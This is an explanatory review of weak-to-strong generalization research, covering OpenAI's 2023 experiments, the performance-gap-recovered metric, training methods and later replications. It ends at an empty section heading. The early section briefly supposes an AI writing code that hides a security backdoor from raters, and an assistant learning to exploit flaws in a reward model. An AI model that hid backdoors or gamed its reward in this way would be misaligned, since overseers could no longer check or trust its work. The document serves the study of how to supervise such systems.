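# What became of weak-to-strong generalization after OpenAI's 2023 results

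## What did OpenAI test in 2023, and what did it find?

In machine learning, weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels performs better than the weaker model. Researchers at OpenAI named the effect in December 2023 and proposed it as a way to study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, a problem that lay mostly in the future. Nobody had a superhuman model to experiment on, so the researchers used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the superhuman AI.

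### Why human feedback needs a competent judge

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The result, called a base model, has not yet been trained to act as an assistant, so it may continue a question instead of answering it. The standard remedy in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read several responses to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developers use these comparisons to train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict which of two responses a person would choose. The assistant then produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and training reinforces the ones that score well.

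All of this assumes that people can tell a good response from a bad one. OpenAI conceded in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), its announcement of the Superalignment team, that the technique relies on people's ability to supervise AI, and that people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than they are. Burns and Izmailov (2024), in *Weak to Strong Generalization*, a talk for OpenAI's online forum, illustrated the easy case with a short piece of code that multiplies a number by two. If the assistant claims that the code multiplies by four, a rater who can read code will see the error and mark the answer down. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the team, described the hard case in *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, where the AI writes a million lines of code in a language it invented. A rater can't tell whether that code hides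 a security backdoor, so training has nothing to reinforce or penalize. Aschenbrenner added that laboratories were already paying expert software engineers to supply ratings for ChatGPT, so the difficulty was already partly real.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a model able to write complicated code probably also has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user wanted. The supervisor would then only need to elicit knowledge the model already has, and flawed labels might be good enough for that.

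It is just as reasonable to expect the opposite, that the student will copy its weak supervisor's mistakes. Training pushes the student to match the supervisor's labels, and the most direct way to do that is to reproduce the wrong ones too. In a preview talk also titled *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns (2023) said he had both intuitions and thought the outcome was unclear in advance.

### Three models for each task

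The experiment has the same three steps whatever the task:

1. Make a weak teacher. The researchers finetuned a small base model (that is, trained it further on one task) with ground-truth labels, meaning labels taken as correct. They then recorded its predictions on examples it had not seen. Those predictions, errors included, became the weak labels.
2. Train a strong student. They finetuned a larger base model on the weak labels alone.
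3. Find the strong ceiling. They finetuned the same larger model on ground-truth labels. Its score stands for what the model can do when training brings out everything it knows about the task.

All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family, which share GPT-4's general architecture and training text. The largest took about ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest. Phrases such as "GPT-2-level teacher" refer only to a model's rough ability, as the experiments did not use GPT-2 itself.

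To score a student, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (strong student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

In an invented example, the weak teacher gets 62% of the answers right, the student gets 63%, and the strong ceiling is 72%. The student gained 1 of a possible 10 points, so its PGR is 0.1, or 10%. A PGR of 0 means the student matches its teacher, 1 means it reaches the ceiling, and a negative value means it does worse than its teacher.

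PGR has two limitations that affect how to read later results. It is a ratio, so when the teacher and ceiling are close together, a single point of accuracy changes it a lot, as in the example. It also requires ground-truth labels, which a person supervising a superhuman system would not have, so it can only be used in experiments where the answers are known. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* still used the same arrangement of models and the same score to grade ideas that AI agents had come up with.

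The OpenAI researchers checked their methods against ground truth many times while developing them, so they may have tuned the methods to the test. To guard against this, they kept the full GPT-4 model and about half of the language datasets out of development.

### Results by task

The first tests used naive finetuning, which means training the student on the weak labels with no additional techniques. The student outperformed its teacher in almost every pairing, by a margin that depended heavily on the task.

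The best results came from 22 standard language datasets covering topics such as ethics, common sense, logical inference and the sentiment of reviews. The researchers converted them all to yes-or-no questions, so blind guessing scores 50%. GPT-4 finetuned on a GPT-2-level teacher's labels typically recovered about half of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. In Burns and Izmailov's example, the teacher reached about 62% and GPT-4 with correct labels about 90%, so recovering half the gap would put the student at about 76%, even though nearly four in ten of its training labels were wrong. Even the weakest teachers gave a PGR above 20%, and PGR rose with the size of the student. That rise is encouraging because the worry is about students that keep growing while their human teachers don't.

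It is less clear how much of this success should be credited to training. On seven of the language datasets, the researchers also tried prompting, which puts a few examples in the model's input instead of finetuning it. With five weakly labeled examples in the prompt, the largest students did about as well as they did after naive finetuning, or better. So for very large models and familiar tasks, the knowledge was easy to elicit, even without finetuning.

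The chess results were more mixed. The student had to produce the best move in a puzzle position, and the teacher's labels were the moves it rated most likely. PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 40% when the teacher was closer to the student in size. For any given teacher, though, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, the reverse of the trend on the language tasks. The base models had seen many chess games during pretraining, and in some cases a large model solved more puzzles before finetuning than after finetuning on a much weaker teacher's labels, even though the finetuned model still outperformed its teacher.

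A smaller test used images instead of language. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labeled photographs to train two students built on DINO, a vision model that had learned from images without category labels. AlexNet scored 56.6%. The stronger student scored 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 41.5%. Burns and colleagues ran this test partly to answer the objection that the large models in their language tests might have seen similar questions and answers in their training text.

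The last task was reward modeling, on the proprietary comparison data that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The weak teacher was a small reward model, and the student was trained on its labels to predict which of two responses people preferred. PGR was usually about 10%, roughly as in the invented example above, where the student recovered one point out of ten. It almost never passed 20%, even when teacher and student were close in size.

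The researchers also measured only accuracy on this task. In ordinary product training, developers then train the assistant against the reward model, and the assistant can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. Burns and colleagues left that step out. Jan Leike, a co-author who also co-led the team, acknowledged in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that the team had not yet studied how well a reward model produced this way would hold up under optimization. A high PGR would therefore have been necessary but not sufficient for practical use, and the PGR was low.

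### Three improvements, and where each failed

Burns and colleagues then tried to raise the scores without giving the student any correct labels. Three methods worked somewhere. None worked everywhere.

The most successful was the confidence loss. In naive finetuning, the student minimizes the cross-entropy (a standard measure of mismatch between predicted probabilities) between its own predictions and the weak labels. Burns and Izmailov pointed out where this leads: with unlimited data and training time, the student would become a copy of its teacher and PGR would fall to zero. The confidence loss adds a second term that rewards the student for trusting its own confident answers:

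L(f) = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

CE is cross-entropy. For an example x, f(x) is the student's predicted probability of "yes", f_w(x) is the weak label, and f̂_t(x) is the student's prediction converted to 1 if it exceeds a threshold t and to 0 otherwise. α is the weight on the second term. It rises from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

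In effect, the student trains on a weighted average of the weak label and its own prediction, with the prediction first converted to 0 or 1. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the weak label is 0.4, which leans toward no, and the student's prediction is 0.9, which becomes 1. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85. The confidence loss therefore lets the student stay with yes, whereas naive finetuning would have pulled it toward no.

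The method had a large effect on the language tasks. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. (The 25% is lower than the "about half" given earlier because it is for the smallest teacher in the study.) The students also copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, as intended.

The confidence loss helped only when the student was much larger than its supervisor. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than naive finetuning. According to Burns and Izmailov, the method also had negative results on two or three of the 22 datasets, mostly datasets that behaved oddly even with correct labels, and it did not improve reward modeling.

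The method also relies on balanced datasets, which let the researchers set the threshold t so that exactly half of each batch of examples counted as yes. They described this balancing as practical only for classification with few categories. The published method therefore could not be used unchanged to train an assistant that writes essays or programs, because such an assistant doesn't choose from a short list of answers.

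In the second method, bootstrapping, a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels new data for the next, and so on up to the largest. Alignment researchers had discussed the idea for years as a way to align future systems: align an AI slightly more capable than people, use it to align the next one, and repeat. In the chess experiment, OpenAI put two intermediate models between the teacher and the final student and used 50,000 new puzzles at each step. Accuracy kept rising as the gap between teacher and student widened, whereas it had leveled off under naive finetuning.

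Preliminary experiments showed only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modeling. The likely reason is that small steps help when PGR is much higher for narrow gaps than for wide ones, as it was in chess. On reward modeling, PGR was low at every gap size, so dividing the gap into smaller steps didn't help.

Generative finetuning was the only one of the three methods that helped with reward modeling. Before training the student on weak labels, the researchers trained it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations in the comparison data. They included both good and bad responses and withheld the human preferences. They wanted to raise salience, meaning how readily a concept is available in the model's internal representations. The concept of "the response a rater would prefer" may not be readily available in a base model, even though the model was trained on a great deal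 of text. In the version of the paper for the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) suggested that this might explain the poor results on reward modeling.

Generative finetuning also improves a model trained on correct labels, so the researchers applied it to the strong ceiling too and measured PGR against the raised ceiling. PGR still rose by approximately 10 to 20% (these must be percentage points, because a relative increase of that size would be too small to allow the next figure). When they also stopped training at the best point, PGR reached about 30 to 40%, comparable with the other tasks. But finding that point required the ground-truth labels, which they acknowledged was cheating and useful only to show what a better stopping rule might achieve. Without it, the gain on reward modeling is 10 to 20 points. Even that may be slightly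 inflated, because the researchers noted that some responses in the conversations may have come from people or stronger models, which could have leaked useful information to the student.

The team also tried other methods, with less success. Discarding the labels the teacher was least sure of helped only when the labels were very bad, around 60% accurate. Several standard ways of limiting how far finetuning can change a model brought no significant improvement, and neither did averaging the model's weights over training or requiring consistent answers to rephrased questions. The researchers did not tune these methods carefully, so the failures are weak evidence about what a more thorough effort could find.

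### What the researchers claimed

Burns and colleagues called their techniques proofs of concept, not practical solutions they recommended deploying. In the company's announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI also called the confidence loss a proof of concept and said that it did not work on ChatGPT preference data. The 2024 conference version listed poor performance on reward modeling, even with the best methods, as a limitation. It also softened the 2023 introduction's claim that naive training from human feedback "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models, changing "will likely" to "may".

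The long-term goal was to build superhuman reward models and safety classifiers from human labels. Developers could use the reward models to train more capable systems and the classifiers to catch dangerous outputs that no person could recognize. Leike did not expect weak-to-strong methods to do this alone and wanted to combine them with scalable oversight, the family of methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. In one of his combinations, people compare responses with an AI assistant's help, and a strong reward model learns from their comparisons. He disliked relying on the student's generalization where nobody could check it, which he called a "leap of faith". He pointed to safer uses, such as getting a second opinion on a model trained by other means.

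Burns and colleagues wrote that success in their setup would also be useful before any superhuman model existed. If GPT-4 could learn to follow instructions from GPT-3-level supervision alone, with no people involved, aligning existing models would become simpler and cheaper.

Most of the good results came from yes-or-no benchmarks that no company needed help with. Reward modeling, the only task taken from the process that produced ChatGPT, had the worst results, and bootstrapping and the confidence loss both failed there. Burns told his preview audience that this setting was arguably the one the team cared about more, and that getting good results in it remained an open problem. In early 2024, a product team that wanted to use fewer human ratings had reason to keep following the research, but the paper gave it no method to adopt.

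In an appendix on how to study future problems, Burns and colleagues warned against prioritizing usefulness today over the long-term problem, a mistake they considered common in alignment research. But they also wrote that if findings like theirs were never useful with current models, that would be evidence that the research was not on the right track.

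## How much research followed, and who did it?

Academics took up the idea quickly. AMiner, a scholarly index, listed 267 citations of the OpenAI paper in June 2025, a year and a half after it came out. *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey of alignment research, first appeared two months before the OpenAI paper and later added a section on weak-to-strong generalization. New papers were still appearing in late 2026. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) came out in September, *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) in October, and *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), on how to choose a weak teacher, in November.

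Citations exaggerate the amount of follow-up research, because a paper can cite Burns and colleagues in one sentence about the future of alignment and never train a student on weak labels. The works that specialists cite when they review their own field are a better guide. In May 2026, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, cited 30 follow-ups in their summary of related work. Nine carry the date 2024, 20 are from 2025 and one is from 2026. They fall into four groups:

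| Kind of work | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Theory of when a student can beat its teacher | 16 |
| New training methods | 8 |
| Studies of the effect's basic properties | 4 |
| New tasks and settings | 4 |

The numbers add up to 32 because two papers are each counted in two groups. Yao and colleagues were writing a theory paper, so they probably cited more theory than a neutral list would include.

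### What the follow-ups studied

Theoretical work started early. NeurIPS 2024, one of the main machine learning conferences, included *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang et al., 2024). Both papers look for conditions under which a model trained on flawed labels outperforms the source of those labels.

Most of the new training methods try to stop the student from learning its teacher's mistakes. Of the eight that Yao and colleagues cited, five combine several weak teachers and three refine the student over repeated rounds. Other methods judge the labels case by case. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a classifier to estimate whether the strong model can already answer a question, and *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a way to learn when to trust the weak teacher.

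Other researchers tried the experiment on new kinds of data. Jeon et al. (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Under Distribution Shifts*, worked on image classification, text classification and preference alignment, which trains a model on comparisons between responses. (Yao and colleagues class this paper as theory, so the table's categories are not strict.) Xue et al. (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested their theory on molecular prediction as well as on 52 language models. Other papers cover planning and, especially in 2026, mathematical reasoning.

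Papers that combine weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight, as Leike had proposed at the outset, are harder to find. One is *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Hao Lang, Fei Huang and Yongbin Li. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides of a question to help a less capable judge decide. Another is *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, which, judging by its title, also uses several models together.

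### Supervision research and benchmark research

In his preview talk, Burns told machine learning researchers that they didn't need to care about alignment to find the problem interesting, because whether a student can outperform its teacher is a natural question in its own right. Some of the researchers who took it up were working on problems other than alignment.

One practical way to tell the two apart is whether the student's training uses correct answers. The OpenAI experiment withheld them to mimic how people would supervise a superhuman system. If a program can check the student's answers, training no longer depends on a supervisor who can't judge the work. A small model may still be useful then, but as a way to help a large one learn better that takes little compute.

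*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) falls on the benchmark side of this line. Its student learns by reinforcement learning, with rewards from an automatic checker. The researchers also use the way a weaker model changed during its own training to adjust the size of the student's updates. The paper cites four other 2026 works that use weaker models to improve the reasoning of stronger ones. In one of these, the student trains only on weak-model reasoning that a check has confirmed.

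The method in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) transfers a skill from a small specialist to a larger generalist. In one version, the researchers take a small model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, compute how its next-word predictions changed, and add that change to the large model's own predictions. The large model then trains to match the sum. The specialist is "weak" only in size. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 51.8, while the large student scored 38.9 before learning from it. The researchers worried that a narrow teacher might damage the student's general ability, which is a concern about building a better model rather than about supervising one that nobody can check.

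*Allspark* (2026) uses the term even more loosely. It trains a weak teacher once and then uses it to guide strong models whose parameters stay fixed. The strong models never train on the teacher's labels, so this is not weak-to-strong generalization in OpenAI's sense. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, also lists two 2024 papers by Alexander Gambashidze and colleagues with "weak-to-strong" in their titles. Both are about detecting objects in three dimensions, a task for which people can usually supply the labels.

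Other papers do pursue the supervision problem. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) defines the aim as eliciting the abilities of superhuman models with human supervision, and it uses OpenAI's setup of weak teacher, student and ceiling. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* has the same motive, and its authors wanted their classifier to work on unfamiliar tasks because they expected people to need it for "future novel and complex tasks".

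Even so, a paper about supervising superhuman AI and a paper about raising benchmark scores may report results on the same kinds of questions. Researchers tested the selective method on science questions, reading comprehension and school mathematics, all with known answers so that they could score the student. Much of the theory is also relevant to both aims, since both can draw on a proof that a student can beat its teacher. It is therefore hard to estimate what percentage of the literature concerns supervision, but the figure is certainly well below what a reader would infer from the citation count.

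### Universities, small models and one frontier laboratory

Burns also told his audience that the experiments needed little computing power and were accessible to academics. OpenAI planned to release its code to help them start.

Academics did much of the work that followed. Institutions or funders are on record for the following seven follow-ups:

- Yao and colleagues worked at four universities in China and Singapore.
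- Princeton's publication record includes Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*.
- The Hebrew University of Jerusalem's record includes Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*.
- *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) credits Chinese public research funding.
- *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) credits public funding from China and Singapore.
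- EleutherAI, a nonprofit that studies open models, ran its own experiments.
- Anthropic had AI agents search for better methods, in the project mentioned earlier.

Anthropic is the only frontier laboratory behind any of the seven papers. Seven papers are too few to estimate its share of the literature, and companies may have run experiments they never published.

The models were small. EleutherAI used models with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), and Anthropic paired a teacher of 0.5 billion with a student of 4 billion. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* used models of up to 14 billion. Anthropic had much larger models, so a limited budget can't be the whole explanation. Small models are also convenient for a project that has to test many ideas.

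These studies tested narrower gaps between small and large models than OpenAI did, which limits what they can show about its results. EleutherAI's larger model had 16 times as many parameters as its smaller one, and Anthropic's had eight times as many. OpenAI's models spanned a ten-million-fold range in pretraining compute. Compute and parameter counts are different measures, but that doesn't explain such a large mismatch. OpenAI got its best result with the confidence loss at the widest gap it tested, so a study with a narrow gap can't check that result directly.

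Open models did allow other kinds of experiment. Yao and colleagues studied hundreds of checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of pretraining) from two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. This let them investigate when in pretraining the effect appears, which is impossible with only the finished model.

### The Superalignment Fast Grants

In the preview talk, Burns also announced that OpenAI would offer outside researchers more than $2 million in prizes for the best work on the paper over the following year, and $7 million in grants for superalignment research more broadly. The prizes never went ahead. According to a note later attached to the talk, the money went into the Superalignment Fast Grants instead.

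In *Superalignment Fast Grants*, OpenAI announced a $10 million program in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised a reply within four weeks of the deadline.

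OpenAI listed weak-to-strong generalization first among the topics it wanted to fund, followed by interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), scalable oversight, and many others, including honesty and resistance to adversarial attacks. The announcement did not set a minimum amount for any topic. The canceled prizes would have been reserved for work on the weak-to-strong paper, so after the money moved into a general fund, none of it was guaranteed to go to that work.

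OpenAI may also have paid for less of this than the name suggests. When Yadav shared the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter wrote, without giving a source, that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organization. If the claim is right, OpenAI contributed at most $5 million.

It is unclear how much weak-to-strong research the program paid for. An author of *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) acknowledged an OpenAI Superalignment grant, so some of the money went to other subjects. Some weak-to-strong work also went ahead without the program, since the funding statements of *Super(ficial)-alignment* and *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* do not mention it. Three papers are too few to show what share of the research depended on the program.

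OpenAI's later support for outside researchers was even broader. Its pilot safety fellowship, running from September 2026 to February 2027, gives fellows a stipend, computing resources and mentorship for independent work on safety and alignment in general, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*.

### How many people work on it

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of only 2 to 20 full-time researchers work on weak-to-strong generalization, despite the steady supply of papers. The same review estimates more than 500 for iterative alignment, which means adjusting current models by optimizing their output. Post-training teams at most laboratories do this work.

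The estimate is rough, with the top of its range ten times the bottom. Arb Research, the consultancy behind the review, warned that its reviewers were not specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry. They used only public information, so they could have missed unpublished work inside companies.

The review also lists only four papers on weak-to-strong generalization, and one of them, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, is mainly about a neighboring subject, judging by its title. Yao and colleagues cited 20 follow-ups from 2025 alone. The counts probably differ partly because Arb Research included only work intended to prevent future AI systems from causing large unintended harm. A theorist interested in learning from noisy labels, or an engineer trying to raise a mathematics score, may not have that aim.

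A small headcount is also compatible with many papers. Suppose 20 papers have five authors each, no author appears twice, and each author spends a tenth of the year on the paper. That makes 100 authors but only ten full-time equivalents, which is within the review's range. The numbers are invented, but it is plausible that many academics write one paper on the subject alongside other work and few make it their main job. Among OpenAI's safety teams in 2025, Arb Research found no named successor to the Superalignment team, which had started this line of research.

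## Did later studies reproduce and improve the gains?

OpenAI's results were open to two doubts at the end of 2023. The effect might be small, or specific to models that nobody outside the company could examine. The techniques that strengthened it might also work only on particular tasks, as already seemed true of the confidence loss and bootstrapping. Later studies provide evidence on both doubts, but they need careful reading because PGR can make a tiny improvement look very large.

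### A replication with open models

In 2024, EleutherAI repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. Qwen1.5 0.5B was the weak teacher and Llama 3 8B the strong student. The researchers used 25 datasets, including OpenAI's 22 language datasets. On four of the 25, the teacher, student and ceiling scores were all almost perfect, which left no gap to recover. On each of the other 21, the student outperformed its teacher.

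The researchers decided when to stop training by testing the student on held-out weak labels, so they didn't need correct answers for that step. Instead of accuracy, they measured ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen "yes" example above a randomly chosen "no" example. The scores therefore can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, but the effect is in the same direction. It appeared in all 21 cases, with a teacher and student from different companies, so it is hard to attribute to luck or to something odd about GPT-4.

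Attempts to improve on plain training went much worse. The confidence loss did best, beating ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. If the two were equally good, a count that lopsided would occur only about 1% of the time. But the count ignores the size of each difference. EleutherAI ran two tests that take size into account and got p-values of .135 and .079, neither of which meets the usual 5% standard. The five defeats must have been fairly large compared with many of the wins.

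None of the other methods helped reliably. In two rounds, the researchers had the student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels. They also tried training only on examples the student was unsure about. Finally, they fitted probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and used them to make predictions, to discard the 10% of labels that looked most doubtful, or to replace all the labels. The probes occasionally performed best but did badly on many datasets.

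EleutherAI concluded that plain training may already be close to eliciting everything the strong model "knows" about these tasks. If so, most of the remaining gap is knowledge that correct labels add, and better ways of using weak labels would recover little of it. The researchers warned that this might not hold for larger models. They also estimated where their pair of models would fall on OpenAI's chart of results, and placed it in a region where the confidence loss had made little difference for OpenAI too.

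### How a fraction of a point can double PGR

Because PGR is a ratio, it depends heavily on the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. With a ceiling of 90%, one extra point of student accuracy raises PGR by 0.5 if the teacher scores 88%, but by only 0.04 if the teacher scores 65%.

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked with short distances. They had two copies of the strong model, Qwen-14B, argue for and against each answer over three turns. They then finetuned four copies of a smaller model, Qwen-7B, on correct labels with the debate transcripts attached to the questions, and averaged the four models' predictions to make the weak labels. The student did better with these labels than with ordinary ones on all four datasets:

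| Dataset | Teacher | Plain student | Student with debate | Ceiling | PGR, plain → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 90.0 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 44% → 77% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 89.9 | 51% → 69% |
| CosmosQA (commonsense reading) | 87.5 | 88.2 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 30% → 57% |
| AnthropicHH (human preferences) | 48.8 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 35% → 70% |

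Going by PGR, debate helped a great deal. Going by accuracy, it added between 0.6 and 1.1 points.

The last row is the worst case because every score in it is within about a point of 50%, so even the model trained on correct labels does roughly as well as random guessing. A 0.7-point change in accuracy doubled PGR, but accuracy near 50% on a test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the change could easily be noise. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) left AnthropicHH out of its experiments because no model seemed to do better than random guessing on it.

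The other three rows are sounder evidence, since the models clearly have some ability on those tasks and the improvements all point the same way. It is less clear what improved. Lang and colleagues used a teacher that had never seen a debate as the baseline for PGR, so the score also includes the gain from better labels. Better labels are a good goal, and the point of scalable oversight, but they don't show that the student generalizes any further beyond its teacher.

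The benefit of debate may also depend on how capable the teacher is. Lang and colleagues avoided GPT-2 as a teacher because they considered it too weak to work closely with a strong model. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate improved on their baselines when the judge was above a certain level of capability.

### Does the confidence loss carry over?

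The same three researchers wrote *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Read together, their two papers make a useful test of OpenAI's most successful technique, because the student is always Qwen-14B while the teacher and the dataset change. Each cell below gives PGR with plain finetuning, then with the confidence loss:

| Teacher | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46% → 61% | 4% → −11% | 21% → 27% |
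| Qwen-1.8B | 45% → 59% | 18% → 33% | 21% → 21% |
| Qwen-7B | 44% → 41% | 51% → 56% | 30% → 17% |

OpenAI found that the confidence loss helped most when the teacher was far weaker than the student. Results on SciQ and CosmosQA fit that pattern, but results on BoolQ do not. With GPT-2 as the teacher, the confidence loss lowered the student's accuracy on BoolQ from 65.9% to 62.2%, which is below the teacher's own 64.9%. Anyone who had chosen the confidence loss because of OpenAI's averages would have ended up with a student worse than its teacher instead of slightly better, and would have needed correct answers to find out.

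The bottom row deserves much less weight because its teacher and ceiling are only 2.3 to 3.9 points of accuracy apart. The seemingly large drop on CosmosQA, from 30% to 17%, comes from a difference of only 0.3 points.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* introduced a method that did better than plain finetuning and five alternative losses in all six combinations of dataset and teacher (GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B). A classifier predicts which questions the strong model can answer correctly, and the student trains on the strong model's own answers to those. For the rest, it trains on the weak labels, adjusted toward the labels of similar questions. With Qwen-1.8B as the teacher, performance gap recovered (PGR) rose from 45% to 71% on SciQ, from 18% to 41% on BoolQ and from 21% to 45% on CosmosQA. Accuracy rose by about 2.5 points on each dataset.

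The comparison isn't quite even, because the classifier learns from correct answers to a different dataset and the rival methods didn't get that help. But the choice of dataset mattered little. When the researchers trained the classifier on each of three other datasets, its accuracy on SciQ stayed between 89.8% and 90.7%, against 88.1% for plain finetuning. That is decent evidence of transfer, though only among short questions with known answers.

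### Written answers and mathematical reasoning

Most of the evidence so far comes from yes-or-no questions, but an assistant has to write its answers. In *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) trained one student on eight datasets at once, covering skills such as arithmetic, planning, reasoning about time and fact-checking. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. With a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 teacher, plain training recovered about 30% of the gap on average, and their method recovered about 50%.

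Their method uses a reward model to select weak labels that are probably correct but differ from what the student would have produced. The student trains first on all the weak labels and then on the selected ones. The method's advantage was smaller for a 7-billion-parameter student, which already scored close to its ceiling. In a further test with a 32-billion-parameter teacher and a 72-billion-parameter student, the method still recovered more than 30% of the gap. This result matters because much of the other evidence comes from much smaller models.

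Good supervision in one skill also seems to do little for another, at least across the eight that Zhou and colleagues tested. When they replaced the mathematics labels with worse ones from a smaller teacher, the student's other skills barely changed. Leaving out mathematics altogether also made little difference to them.

On harder mathematics, plain training can achieve almost nothing. Junhao Shi and colleagues, in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, used Llama 3 8B Instruct to teach Llama 3 70B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The teacher scored 74.8%, the student 75.2% and the ceiling 80.4%, a PGR of 7%. They then improved the training data in two stages:

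1. The teacher writes ten worked solutions to each question. The researchers keep a question only if a large enough share of the ten reach the same answer, and train the student on what is left.
2. The student answers the discarded questions itself. The researchers add back the ones where its answers agree with each other and train the original strong model again on the larger set.

The second stage exists because filtering also removes hard questions. As the filter tightened, the average difficulty of the training questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a scale of 1 to 5, and the share of some topics fell by more than half.

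The first stage raised the student's GSM8K score to 80.3% and the second to 81.5%. On MATH, a harder benchmark, the student scored 35.2%, compared with 27.2% with plain training. These are substantial gains in accuracy, and they put the student above its supposed ceiling, with a PGR of about 121% on both benchmarks.

A PGR above 100% is a sign that the ceiling was too low. The teacher was a chat model already trained on a lot of other data, and its step-by-step solutions may have been better teaching material than the benchmark's reference solutions. The worked steps were certainly important. When Shi and colleagues repeated the plain GSM8K experiment with only the final answers, the student scored 13.6%, below its teacher's 14.6%.

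The result has two other limitations. The best filter threshold differed from task to task, and the researchers found it through extensive experiments, leaving automatic selection to future work. Also, most of the MATH scores come from only 500 questions. For the DeepSeek models in the same study, the teacher and ceiling were 8.2 points apart, so a single question changed PGR by 2.4 points. One student with a PGR of 100% on those 500 questions had a PGR of 76% on the full test of 5,000. The best two-stage student fell from 127% to 107%, so the improvement held up on the larger test but was smaller.

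The studies also appear to disagree about whether a student can improve by learning from its own labels. EleutherAI saw no consistent gain, and Zhou and colleagues saw performance fall, which they blamed on the student's overconfidence. Shi and colleagues got a gain, but it seems to have come from the filter. Without the filter, adding the student's answers left GSM8K accuracy unchanged or lowered it by up to 1.2 points.

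Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, were more pessimistic about repairing labels. In their GSM8K experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weak labels. They also studied label refinement, in which the strong model sees some weakly labeled examples, writes new answers and trains on them. Refinement still fell short of training on "gold" answers.

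Somerstep and colleagues' proof explains why that might be unavoidable. They treat a strong model as a mixture of hidden concepts, or ways of responding, and assume that alignment changes the proportions of the mixture. In refinement, the model has to infer the right concept from the weak examples. If a wrong concept could have produced the same examples, the model gives it some weight, and the error carries over into the new answers however many questions the researchers collect. Under the same assumptions, a different procedure would converge on the right answer, so the necessary information is available. But they describe that procedure as idealized and possibly impractical for tasks like mathematical reasoning.

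One team's students beat the ceiling on GSM8K while another's stayed below it, probably in part because the teams got their correct answers from different sources. Somerstep and colleagues took their gold answers from a capable language model, whereas Shi and colleagues used the benchmark's own. Better reference solutions raise the ceiling, which lowers the PGR even if the student performs equally well.

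### When the teacher meets unfamiliar data

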